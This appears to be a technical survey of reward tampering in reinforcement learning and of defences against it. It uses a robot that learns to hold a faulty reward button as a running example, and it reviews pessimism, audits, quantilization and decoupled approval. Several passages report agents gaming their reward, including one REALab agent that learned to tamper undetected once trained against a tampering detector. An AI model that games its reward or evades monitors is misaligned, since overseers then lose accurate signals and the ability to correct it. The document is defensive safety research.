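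Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that a specially prepared learner can meet this standard using an expected fraction ρ√(ln T) of the computation needed to retrain from scratch. T is the number of episodes, and ρ limits how much one episode can change the learner's output. With a million episodes and ρ = 0.1, the expected fraction is about 37%. A smaller ρ reduces the computation needed for deletion but requires more noise during training, which worsens the learner's performance. The proof applies to problems small enough to list every state in a table, so it doesn't cover DreamerV3.

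Data attribution tries to identify which steps caused a behavior. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step's influence as the change in some target measure if the developer removed the step and reran training. A step can act through later updates to the network and through the new data that the changed policy collects. In tests with PPO over two rounds of training, the estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.2 with the measured effects of removing data. Leaving out the effect through new data made almost no difference. For a tampering event, that effect includes the robot's return visits, so it could matter much more over a longer run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always be small.

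The filtering method RINSE trains for up to five rounds, scores the steps, then returns to the starting checkpoint and retrains without the most harmful ones. Across six tasks, it needed an average of 42.8% less experience to match standard PPO. In *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which scores steps within a single round, removing every step with a negative score often worked worse than removing only some.

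RINSE would probably miss the robot's tampering because it estimates its target from recorded rewards. A tampered step that trains the policy to return to the button raises the recorded return, so RINSE would tend to score the step as helpful. To find such steps, a developer would have to base the target on the intended reward.

Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, design the agent so that they can remove the influence of a group of experiences without retraining. They build the policy and the value function from 20 small networks each, and train only a random half of them on each group of 5,000 steps. To remove a group's influence, they switch to the networks that did not train on it. Estimating the influence of every group took about a day on a simulated humanoid, compared with an estimated 462 days for retraining once per group.

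They also tested corrupted rewards by adding 5,000 steps, with rewards multiplied by −100, halfway through training on eight control tasks. Switching off the most harmful group improved returns, most clearly in a swimming task, and substantially reduced errors in the value estimates in six of the eight tasks. However, the corrupted steps appeared to reduce those errors, so the method did not reliably identify them as the cause. The reversed rewards also generally drove the agent away from good behavior rather than attracting it to a particular place, as the button would.

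The method is poorly suited to a brief accident. Hiraoka and colleagues found that single steps have negligible influence, and the robot's 15 tampered steps would share a group with 4,985 ordinary ones. Switching off one group also removes part of what the agent learned from other groups, because any two groups share about half of their assignments. Measuring the effect on returns can take up to three million extra steps in the environment, three times the length of the robot's run.

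## Making the agent cautious about high predicted rewards

Deleting or relabeling a tampering event works only after somebody has noticed it. Pessimism, which lowers predicted rewards where the agent has little data, does not depend on anyone noticing the event. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the general form

r̃ = r̂ − λu

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the model's uncertainty, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. The usual way to estimate u is to train several reward heads, called an ensemble, and measure how much their predictions differ. Heads that start from different random weights and train on different data tend to disagree where data are scarce and agree where data are plentiful.

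### How the penalty fades

If every head trains on every transition and the pressed button looks distinctive, a few dozen replays of a single accidental press may train all the heads to predict 5 there. The heads then no longer disagree, and the penalty disappears before it can make the agent cautious. DreamerV3 makes early agreement more likely because it initializes the reward head's output weights to zero, so all the heads would start from the same prediction.

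A developer can keep the heads apart by giving each one a random part of the data. Suppose each visit to the button enters a given head's training data with probability q. Heads that train on at least one visit learn to predict 5, and the others predict 0. After n visits, the share of heads that predict 5 is on average p = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With the standard deviation as u, the penalized reward in a large ensemble is

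r̃ = 5(p − λ√(p(1 − p)))

The table gives this value for λ = 2. Returning to a button ten steps away is worthwhile above 0.11.

| Visits | Every head trains on every visit | Each head trains on half | Each head trains on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.7 | −1.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If each head trains on half of the visits, the penalty keeps the robot at work after the first visit but fails after the third. If each head trains on a tenth of them, the penalty fails after the sixteenth. A larger λ helps only a little, because with half of the visits per head, the penalty lasts for about log₂(1 + λ²) visits. λ would have to be about 32 for the penalty to last ten visits.

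The penalty removes the robot's reason to return, so the later visits have to be accidents too. At three accidents per million steps, the third comes after about a million steps on average and the sixteenth after more than five million. How long the penalty works depends on how often exploration reaches the button. Chance also matters in small ensembles. With five heads that each train on half of the visits, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five train on the first one, which leaves no penalty.

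Pessimism also penalizes legitimate rewards that are unexpectedly high. If the designers add a second task with a reward of 0.3 per step, half of the heads predict 0.3 after the first attempt, and the penalized reward is −0.15. The robot then avoids the better task until it has tried it a few more times through exploration. In DreamerV3, the developer also has to penalize or remove the recorded rewards that train the critic, because these bypass the reward heads.

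### Errors that all the heads share

After 1,000 visits the heads agree, and all of them are wrong about the intended reward. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that when a panel of AI models grades answers, the grades alone cannot reveal an error that all the graders share. The grades would be the same if an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every grader's error were lower by that amount. Likewise, if all the robot's heads predict 5, their predictions are equally consistent with an intended reward of 5 and with an intended reward of 0 that every head overestimates by 5.

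They also calculate how much averaging helps. If each of J graders has errors with variance σ² and the average correlation between graders is ρ, then

variance of the average grade's error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

average disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, 92% of the error variance remains after averaging and only 8% appears as disagreement. Reward heads that train on the same corrupted readings are an extreme case of this correlation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, training on its average reward approaches the best possible outcome if the individual reward models are unbiased, but approaches the policy that is best for the biased reward if they share a bias.

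### What offline methods guarantee

Pessimism about learned models became popular in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) train a policy inside a learned world model and subtract λu from the reward, where u is an upper bound on the error in the predicted next state. They prove that a policy's penalized return in the model never exceeds its return in the real environment, so a policy that scores well despite the penalty also does well in the real environment.

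If no reward exceeds r_max, the proof allows λ = γr_max/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.99 and recorded rewards of up to 5, λ is 495, so an error bound of 0.01 subtracts 4.95 from the reward at each step, which would cancel nearly all of a false reward of 5. However, u measures uncertainty about what happens next, and a robot that leans on a button is easy to predict, so the penalty may be small. The proof also assumes that the model and the real environment have the same reward function. If that function is the observed reward, the guarantee applies to the recorded return, which includes the false rewards.

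*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. When an imagined rollout enters a region where the model is too uncertain, the rollout moves to a state it can never leave, often with a large negative reward. The original method takes the reward function as given, while *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyzes a variant that learns it. A recent successor, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ends the rollout with zero further reward and no extra penalty. This would be risky for an agent like the Reacher arm, whose ordinary rewards are never positive, because ending a rollout early could look better than doing the task.

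An offline agent's uncertainty about the button stays the same because it cannot go back there, but an online agent can return and collect data that remove the uncertainty penalty. Caution during an offline phase also may not carry over to online learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative offline training made reward hacking worse when reasoning models continued to learn online.

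### An idealized pessimist

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, ask what a pessimistic agent could guarantee with unlimited computing power. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many possible world models. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case across those models. If a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe, seems likely to do much better, the agent may let the mentor act instead.

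Cohen and Hutter prove that, for a broad class of events that have never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause one. Their proof uses a model that matches the real environment until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, no observation can count against this model. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it under consideration, and the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most

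(1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to this model. If w is 1%, keeping the risk to 1% requires β = 0.9999.

This protection ends with the first press of the button. If the mentor accidentally presses it and the agent records a reward of 5, that rules out the model that predicted zero reward. Cohen and Hutter prove that the models under consideration eventually predict the agent's real observations and rewards correctly, so they would come to predict the 5.

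There is an informal argument that a pessimistic agent would avoid wireheading. Suppose the agent has two plausible models, one that ties reward to whatever number someone enters at a keyboard and another that ties it to how satisfied the operators are. The second model assigns a low value to taking over the keyboard, so the pessimistic agent does not do it. This argument stops working once tampering has produced a high reward, because the second model predicted a low one.

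### A penalty that does not fade

A novelty detector's signal does not fade if the detector stops learning before the first accident. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use such a detector when a language model writes many answers to a problem and a reward model picks the best. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error is larger on unusual answers, and they subtract this error from the reward model's score.

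On GSM8K, a set of math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% when answers were picked by reward alone, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. With the penalty, accuracy was 81.1% at 512 answers. The small network had trained only on GSM8K, and the method was less effective on BigBench-Hard, a different set of reasoning tasks. Accuracy there fell from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty and from 17.3% to 1.7% without it.

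A developer could train a similar network for the robot on clean data and then keep it fixed. If the pressed button looks distinctive, the network would still treat it as unusual after 1,000 visits. It would also treat every legitimate change in the robot's surroundings as unusual until the developer retrained it. Yu, Wu and Block tested the method on choosing between answers, so its effect on an agent that keeps acting and learning is uncertain.

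### Exploration bonuses reward the same disagreement

Many agents have a reason to seek out the uncertain states that pessimism avoids. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced Plan2Explore, which trains five small networks to predict features of the next camera image. The variance of their predictions serves as a reward, so the agent uses its world model to plan how to reach places where their predictions differ. The reward shrinks as the agent collects data there. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses the same kind of reward to train world models for self-driving cars.

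If a developer applies a bonus and a penalty to the same disagreement, they partly cancel. Suppose each reward head trains on half of the visits, the penalty is 2 standard deviations, and the bonus is η standard deviations. After one visit, the robot's score at the button is

2.5 − (2 − η) × 2.5

This passes the threshold of 0.11 once η exceeds about 1.04. The bonus in DreamerV3-XP creates this conflict directly because it is based on disagreement about reward.

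Plan2Explore's networks predict images, so its bonus can differ from the disagreement among reward heads. But a button that lights up is new to both the networks and the reward heads. The bonus also draws the robot toward the button before the first accident. This makes accidents more frequent, and the reward heads come to agree as they train on these visits.

Separating exploration from the task can help. Plan2Explore first explores without any task reward, then receives a reward function, trains a reward head on the stored data and learns the task in imagination. If the designers' function labels the stored steps correctly, earlier visits to the button do no harm. If the labels come from the faulty sensor, the data may contain so many 5s that the heads agree from the start.

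### Clipping rewards and planning less far ahead

Clipping the recorded reward limits how attractive a false reading can be. The limit would have to be about 0.11, barely more than the robot earns by working, to stop it from returning to a button ten steps away that it can hold down. A limit of 1 would stop it from returning for a one-time bonus, since that is worthwhile only if the reading is at least 2.1.

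Clipping is most useful when the designers know the highest reward the agent can get without tampering. In Reacher this is zero, so with a limit of zero, the false bonus of 50 would count for no more than one perfect step. In Rocks and Diamonds, a diamond gives a reward of 1 per step, so with a limit of 1, a rock would still count as much as a diamond after the agent pressed the switch. These are calculations from the reward rules, since Opryshko and colleagues did not test clipping. Metoyer's experiments with a capped reward showed that even a cap on the total reward from tampering may not be enough.

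A lower discount factor γ makes distant buttons less attractive. The robot ignores a button that is ten steps away and gives a reward of 5 per step only if γ is below about 0.68. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is then about three steps at most, which is too short for most useful tasks. The robot would still press the button whenever it wandered close enough. Shortening imagined rollouts without changing γ has much less effect, because the critic estimates the reward beyond the end of each rollout.

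*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan with an inaccurate world model. An inaccurate model can favor one policy when the real environment favors another. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε in both directions as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

Here δ is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, measured as total variation distance. For ε = 1, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ, so an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, or a discount of about 0.91. DreamerV3's default discount of 0.997 gives a horizon of about 333 steps, which would require an error below roughly 0.0009%.

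This bound covers errors in the predicted dynamics. It assumes the model and the real environment share one reward function, so it doesn't protect against a false reward that the real channel delivers. If the robot's world model predicted every movement perfectly, δ would be zero and the bound would allow any horizon. But the plan to hold the button would still score higher than working, and the observed reward would confirm this ranking.

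At the button, the observed reward conflicts with the intended reward. The same work proves that two reward functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds at any discount factor if the set of available policies is rich enough, as the set of all stationary policies is.

### Freezing the reward head

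If a developer stops training the reward head before the first accident, false readings cannot change its weights. Opryshko and colleagues tested this in their seven environments by freezing a reward model trained on clean data, while the policy and critic kept learning from its predictions instead of the recorded rewards.

These agents matched agents that learned from the intended reward in five of the seven environments: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. Also freezing the policy worked much worse in the three robot environments, so the benefit came from protecting the reward model while the agent continued to improve.

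In Absent Supervisor, performance on the intended task collapsed. Nine of the ten runs ended below the worst run that learned from the intended reward. The clean copy of this environment always has a supervisor, so the reward model had never trained on situations without one. The observed return also stayed low, which suggests the model's predictions were inaccurate in those situations.

The frozen model also failed in Tomato Watering, because freezing protects the reward function's weights but not its inputs, and the bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. The observed return rose well above what real watering could produce, while real performance dropped.

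In one Ant run, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model. The predicted return rose far above anything the agent could achieve, and performance on the task collapsed. This failure barely changed the average over ten runs, so a developer needs to look at each run separately.

Freezing the reward model is harder in DreamerV3 because its reward head receives the world model's internal state, while the reward model in these experiments received the state directly. If the world model keeps training, the same situation may later produce different activations, and the frozen head may predict the wrong reward from them. The developer could freeze the parts that produce this internal state, or keep retraining the head on the original clean data.

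A frozen head also cannot learn a new task. Suppose the designers add a task that gives a reward of 0.3 per step, three times what the robot gets now. At a discount of 0.99, the new task is worth 30 and the old one 10, but the frozen head may still predict zero for the new one. The robot then ignores the better task until someone collects clean examples and updates the head. During each update, a false reading can again do damage.

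### Staying close to a known safe policy

Another option is to restrict how the agent behaves. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They assume that the observed and intended rewards are correlated in the situations that this policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. Their method maximizes

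J(π) − λ√χ²(μ_π, μ_base)

where J(π) is the discounted average of the observed reward per step. The occupancy measure μ_π gives the discounted share of time that policy π spends in each state and action. The divergence χ² becomes very large if the new policy spends much of its time where the base policy rarely goes. With a suitable λ, the objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in intended reward.

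Developers of language models often penalize changes in action probabilities instead, using a measure called KL divergence. This penalty could fail to keep the robot from the button, because ten slightly unusual steps may be enough to reach it. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two approaches in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and language-model training. Penalizing changes in occupancy led to a higher true reward in all four.

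The weight λ must be small enough that the best honest policy scores higher than the base policy, and large enough that the exploit scores lower than the best honest policy. Suppose the base policy spends 95% of its time on a job that gives a reward of 0.1 per step and 5% on one that gives 0.2. It also spends 15 steps in a million at the button by accident. The best honest policy does only the better job.

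| Policy | Observed reward per step | √χ² from base policy | KL from base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Best honest | 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Holding the button | 4.5 | 233 | 10 |

With √χ², λ must lie between about 0.019 and 0.022. With KL divergence between the same occupancy measures, λ would have to be both above 0.62 and below 0.032, so no value works. If the base policy spent more than about 20 steps in a million at the button, no value would work for √χ² either. A base policy that sometimes tampers by accident therefore gives much weaker protection.

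*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) extends this approach by training the policy against the worst reward function that still has a given correlation with the observed one. In five environments, the resulting agents earned more in the worst case than agents using the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. The guarantee applies only to policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits. This restriction rules out pressing the button if the reference policy never presses it, but it also rules out any honest activity the reference policy never tried.

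Opryshko and colleagues checked whether a suitable λ existed in their gridworlds. For each of ten runs, they compared a safe reference policy, a policy that exploited the fault and a policy that had learned from the intended reward. They built two versions of each policy from its learned action values. The softmax version gives higher-valued actions a higher probability, while the ε-greedy version acts randomly 5% of the time and otherwise takes the highest-valued action. The table shows the share of runs in which some λ ranked the intended-reward policy first.

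| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight worked in any run. Where a weight did work, the right value could differ from run to run, and a developer who doesn't know the intended reward would have trouble finding it. The test is strict because a weight passes only if it ranks the best honest policy first. A weight that fails could still produce a safe policy that improves on the reference by a smaller amount.

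## Checking rewards against a source the agent cannot corrupt

Pessimism and behavioral limits affect how an agent uses its recorded rewards, but they cannot establish whether a particular reading is correct. Checking a reading requires a second measurement from a source that the agent's actions do not affect. For the robot, the source could be a person who watches a recording, or a separately wired camera that detects whether the dishes are clean.

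### Why ordinary validation misses the fault

Developers usually test a predictor on data held back from training. Suppose the buffer contains a million steps, 15 of them with a false reward of 5, and the developer holds back a random tenth. On average, 1.5 of the false readings end up in the held-back data, still labeled 5. A reward head that predicts 5 at the button scores better on this data than one that predicts the intended reward of 0, so the validation error falls as the head learns the false reward.

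The developer can also check the reward head against a held-out set of trusted data, whose recorded rewards are known to be correct. If the developer collected this set before the accident, the check will miss the tampering, because the set contains no states where the button is pressed. The head's prediction for those states can rise from 0 to 5 without changing its error on the set.

Even with correct labels for the button, the predictor's error there would barely change the average error over the whole buffer. An error of 5 on 15 steps in a million raises the mean squared error by 0.000375, the same as an error of about 0.02 on every step. The check therefore has to concentrate on the states that the agent has recently started to favor.

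*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with such a check. A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the observed reward, but the code did badly on high-quality held-out tests. The model had learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. The held-out tests revealed this because the experimenters ran them on code the model produced after training.

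### Where to measure

The developer can look for places that the robot visits more often than before, or where the critic's estimate has risen sharply. The developer can also use imagined rollouts to spot a possible problem before the robot's second real visit. The states with the highest predicted rewards in those rollouts are good candidates for independent measurement.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST around this idea. It uses a world model to generate hypothetical behavior, asks a user to label it, and trains a reward model on the labels. Some queries maximize predicted reward, to find states the reward model wrongly rates as good. Others maximize disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, minimize predicted reward, or maximize novelty.

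In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it afterwards. ReQueST's reward model learned to recognize the trap without the agent going there, and the agent then avoided it. Two comparison methods used labels only for states the agent reached in training, so they never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The users were simulated and always gave correct labels, so the experiment tests which states to have users label, not how to handle a corrupted channel.

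Soon after the robot's reward head learned the false reward, it would probably produce high-scoring rollouts that end at the button. A person who saw the robot leaning on a wall in these rollouts could label those steps 0, if the world model's images were clear enough to judge.

### How many steps to measure

If the developer measures each step independently with probability p, the chance of measuring at least one of m tampered steps is

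1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

| Share of steps measured | 5 tampered steps | 15 tampered steps | 300 tampered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 95% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | 96% | over 99.9% |

A 1% audit is therefore good at catching habits but poor at catching single accidents. On average, it first detects tampering at the hundredth tampered step. If the robot holds the button for 15 steps per visit, that step falls in the seventh visit, by which time the habit has probably formed.

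Sampling newly favored states more heavily can catch more tampering with fewer measurements. Suppose these states account for 1% of a million steps. Measuring 20% of those steps and 0.5% of the rest takes about 6,950 measurements, compared with 10,000 for a uniform 1% audit. If the button is among the favored states, the chance of catching at least one of 15 tampered steps rises from 14% to 96%.

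This may not hold after a first visit. To cover that case, the developer can also measure every step whose recorded reward exceeds the robot's previous maximum, which adds only 15 measurements here. This rule misses false readings within the normal range.

The measurements should be spread over individual steps rather than whole sequences. Measuring 1% of the 64-step sequences takes as many measurements as measuring 1% of the steps, but has only about a 1.2% chance of including any part of a 15-step press.

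### Thresholds, false alarms and responses

An audit raises an alarm when the observed reward exceeds the independent measurement by more than a threshold. Suppose the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 1.5 would then produce about 13 or 14 false alarms in 10,000 measurements. A uniform 1% audit would include only 0.15 of the 15 tampered steps on average, so nearly 99% of alarms would be false. Raising the threshold to 2 reduces expected false alarms to 0.3 and still catches a false reading of 5.

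Small inflations are much harder to detect, yet a predicted reward just above 0.11 is enough to make the robot return to the button. The developer would have to average about 330 measurements of the same place to detect a discrepancy of 0.11 as confidently as a discrepancy of 2.

Genuine discoveries can also set off alarms, because the reward-discrepancy trigger that Opryshko and colleagues use compares each recorded reward with the agent's own prediction and so reacts to any surprising reward. An independent measurement can confirm that such a reward is real. If the robot finds a new task worth 0.3 per step, the recorded reward and the independent measurement are both 0.3. False alarms remain possible when the independent source undervalues the discovery. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that top players first took for a blunder and later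 considered brilliant.

A reasonable response to an alarm has four steps:

1. Keep the sequence out of training for both the reward head and the critic. If the alarm is false, the agent loses only some time.
2. Repeat the measurement, preferably with a different source.
3. Measure the steps before and after it, to find out whether the fault ended when the robot released the button.
4. If the reward is genuine, release the sequence. If it is false, repair the channel, then relabel the data or roll the agent back.

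Adding the audited labels to the buffer is not enough, because correcting 1% of the readings at the button would lower the average there only from 5 to 4.95. The developer should also keep some measurements out of training to test the corrected head.

### Why the agent needs outside evidence

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent cannot solve this problem from its own rewards without further assumptions. Their corrupt-reward decision process has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, intended rewards r between 0 and 1, and the corruption function C(s, r) described earlier. They judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less intended reward it earns than the best policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment and the corruption.

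The no-free-lunch theorem in "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" shows that if any intended reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which the intended reward is 1 − r and the corruption function is

C′(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x)

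Since C′(s, 1 − r) = C(s, r), the observed rewards are identical and the agent behaves the same way in both. If it collects an intended reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original. The best policy in the mirror image collects t − m, so the agent's average regret over the two environments is

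½[(M − G) + ((t − m) − (t − G))] = ½(M − m)

Its regret in at least one of them is no smaller than this average. The worst policy has regret M − m, and applying the argument to the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

In the shower example, the robot might suspect that the high reward in the shower is false and bake cakes instead. But its records are equally consistent with the shower reward being real and the cake reward being false.

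Everitt and colleagues then assume that the designers have made some states safe from corruption and that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. These assumptions do not protect an agent that maximizes observed reward. With n risky states and q of at least 2, its regret per step can be as high as 1 − 1/n, or 0.99 when n is 100. The same bound applies to a Bayesian agent that treats rewards only as evidence about the intended reward. The bound holds even if high intended rewards are common and the agent can reach and stay in any state.

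Both agents fail because each state is "self-observing", so the only evidence about the reward at the button comes from readings taken there. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful.

When at most q states are corrupt, the agent can provably learn every intended reward in finite time if each state's reward is observable from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer because at most q of the observations are wrong. With one corrupt state, three observations from different states are enough.

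An audit by a person in a secure laboratory counts as observation from a safe state. Several sensors count as separate observers only if the same fault cannot corrupt them all, so an ensemble of reward heads trained on the same readings does not qualify. Watching a supervisor act is a weaker check than asking for an evaluation, because the supervisor's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states, and a corrupt state can make the agent misread those actions.

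### Quantilization

When no outside evidence is available, the agent can optimize less aggressively. A quantilizing agent explores all states, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. It avoids corrupt states with high probability if they are a small minority of the high-reward states.

Everitt and colleagues assume that at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states have a reward of δ or more. If a fraction a of all states is corrupt, the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most a/(1 − δ), and otherwise earns at least δ. Its regret per step is therefore at most

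1 − δ(1 − a/(1 − δ))

The bound is smallest at δ = 1 − √a, where it equals 1 − (1 − √a)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06.

They tested this on the small grid where Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. The table shows the average intended reward per step:

| Agent | One good tile | Four good tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.009 |
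| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.765 |

Results varied widely between runs, as expected from an agent that picks a tile and stays there. The formula's recommended threshold for this grid, 0.8, did worst when there was one good tile. Most tiles then had a reward of only 0.1, so the assumption that high rewards are common did not hold.

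The robot's case is worse. If the developer rescales its rewards so that the button's 5 becomes 1, ordinary work earns 0.02. With any threshold above 0.02, the robot can choose only the button. With a threshold of 0.02 and 1,000 ordinary work states, it has about a 0.1% chance of choosing the button, but the developer has to know what a normal reward is to set this threshold. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version for tasks where an agent cannot stay in one state, but it evaluates every fixed policy and they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

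### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval applies the idea of outside evidence to single actions. Uesato and colleagues replace reward with approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that accounts for its long-term consequences. The agent therefore maximizes only the next rating (a discount factor of 0).

At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, the query k. Training then makes k more or less likely depending on the rating. If a tampers with the feedback, the inflated rating goes to whichever action was drawn as k.

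Suppose the robot chooses between working and pressing the button with equal probability. The supervisor rates working 1 and pressing 0, and pressing adds 5 to whatever rating arrives next:

| Action taken | Query | Supervisor's rating | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Work | Press | 0 | 0 |
| Press | Work | 1 | 6 |
| Press | Press | 0 | 5 |

An agent that always asks about the action it has taken sees only the first and last rows, so it prefers pressing. The decoupled agent sees all four rows, and its average ratings are 3.5 for working and 2.5 for pressing, which preserves the true difference of 1.

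The general proof assumes that tampering adds an amount b(s′), which depends on the state s′ that follows the action but not on the query. With d(s, k) for the supervisor's rating, the expected policy-gradient update is

E[(d(s, k) + b(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)]

Because the agent draws a and k independently, s′ tells us nothing about k, and the expression separates into

E[d(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

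The last factor is the sum of ∇π(k | s) over all queries, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The expected update is therefore the same as without tampering, although the inflated ratings still add noise.

Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the rating specifically for queries about themselves. If pressing the button in the example produced a 5 only when the query was also "press," pressing would average 2.5 and working 1, so the agent would learn to press. But if it pressed only 10% of the time, pressing would average 0.5, and training would still favor work. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspect that the method can tolerate such actions if they are rare.

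The proof does not apply to a reward head that feeds a planner. Suppose a developer trains the head on decoupled ratings, and the robot presses the button on 10% of the steps when it is next to the button. Ratings there are then inflated by 0.5 on average, whatever the query. This inflation does not affect comparisons between actions within one state, but a planner that adds up predicted ratings over several states would still steer the robot toward the button. Subtracting the average rating in each state would remove the inflation, and would suit an agent that looks only one rating ahead.

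### The Unlock Door experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, the simulator where block positions encode the agent's feedback. In the Unlock Door task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor.

Kumar and colleagues designed REALab to measure tampering as the gap between the value written to the blocks and the value the agent reads. In these experiments, an episode counted as tampering if the gap ever exceeded 10. The results, from 2020, are averages over two training runs per agent:

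| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector in the reward | 84% | 1.2 |
| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

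Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients tampered as often as the agent with a secure channel. The secure-channel agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a baseline for accidental contact. Approval agents without decoupling tampered far less than agents trained with standard learning, so much of the improvement came from approval and short-sighted optimization. These approval agents disturbed the blocks mainly when the route to the apples passed close by.

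The approval ratings came from a network trained with secure rewards. A person would have a harder task, because they would have to judge the long-term value of actions the agent never carried out.

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labeled examples. Its predicted probability of tampering lowered the agent's reward, and the episode ended if the probability exceeded 0.5. On a separate, already trained agent, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to tamper undetected, and did so in 46% of episodes. The difference between 84% and 78% means little, because standard agents varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

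A detector's accuracy on existing agents is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on an agent that trains against it. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. The audit alarm has a similar role if it goes to the developer and never enters the reward. The detector could still work early in training and fail later, after the agent's behavior has changed.

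### Later work and learned reward models

The agents in Unlock Door are model-free and have no reward head. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest later experiment with a planning agent, which applied ReQueST to a similar apple-collecting task. In one version, a pair of blocks encoded the recorded reward, as in REALab. People explored the environment for 160 hours in total to provide data for a world model. Contractors then spent 10 hours rating imagined rollouts, including some that the reward model predicted would score highest or lowest. The agent planned with the learned world model and reward model.

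A model-free agent trained on the recorded reward pushed the blocks apart and barely collected apples. Only ReQueST could do the task, although its agent still sometimes touched the blocks, especially in small arenas. The raters had instructions to give negative rewards near the blocks, so the method depends on people recognizing the danger. ReQueST's reward model never trained on the corruptible reward and stayed fixed after deployment. The experiment supports using independent labels with a planner, but it does not test auditing a reward head that keeps learning.

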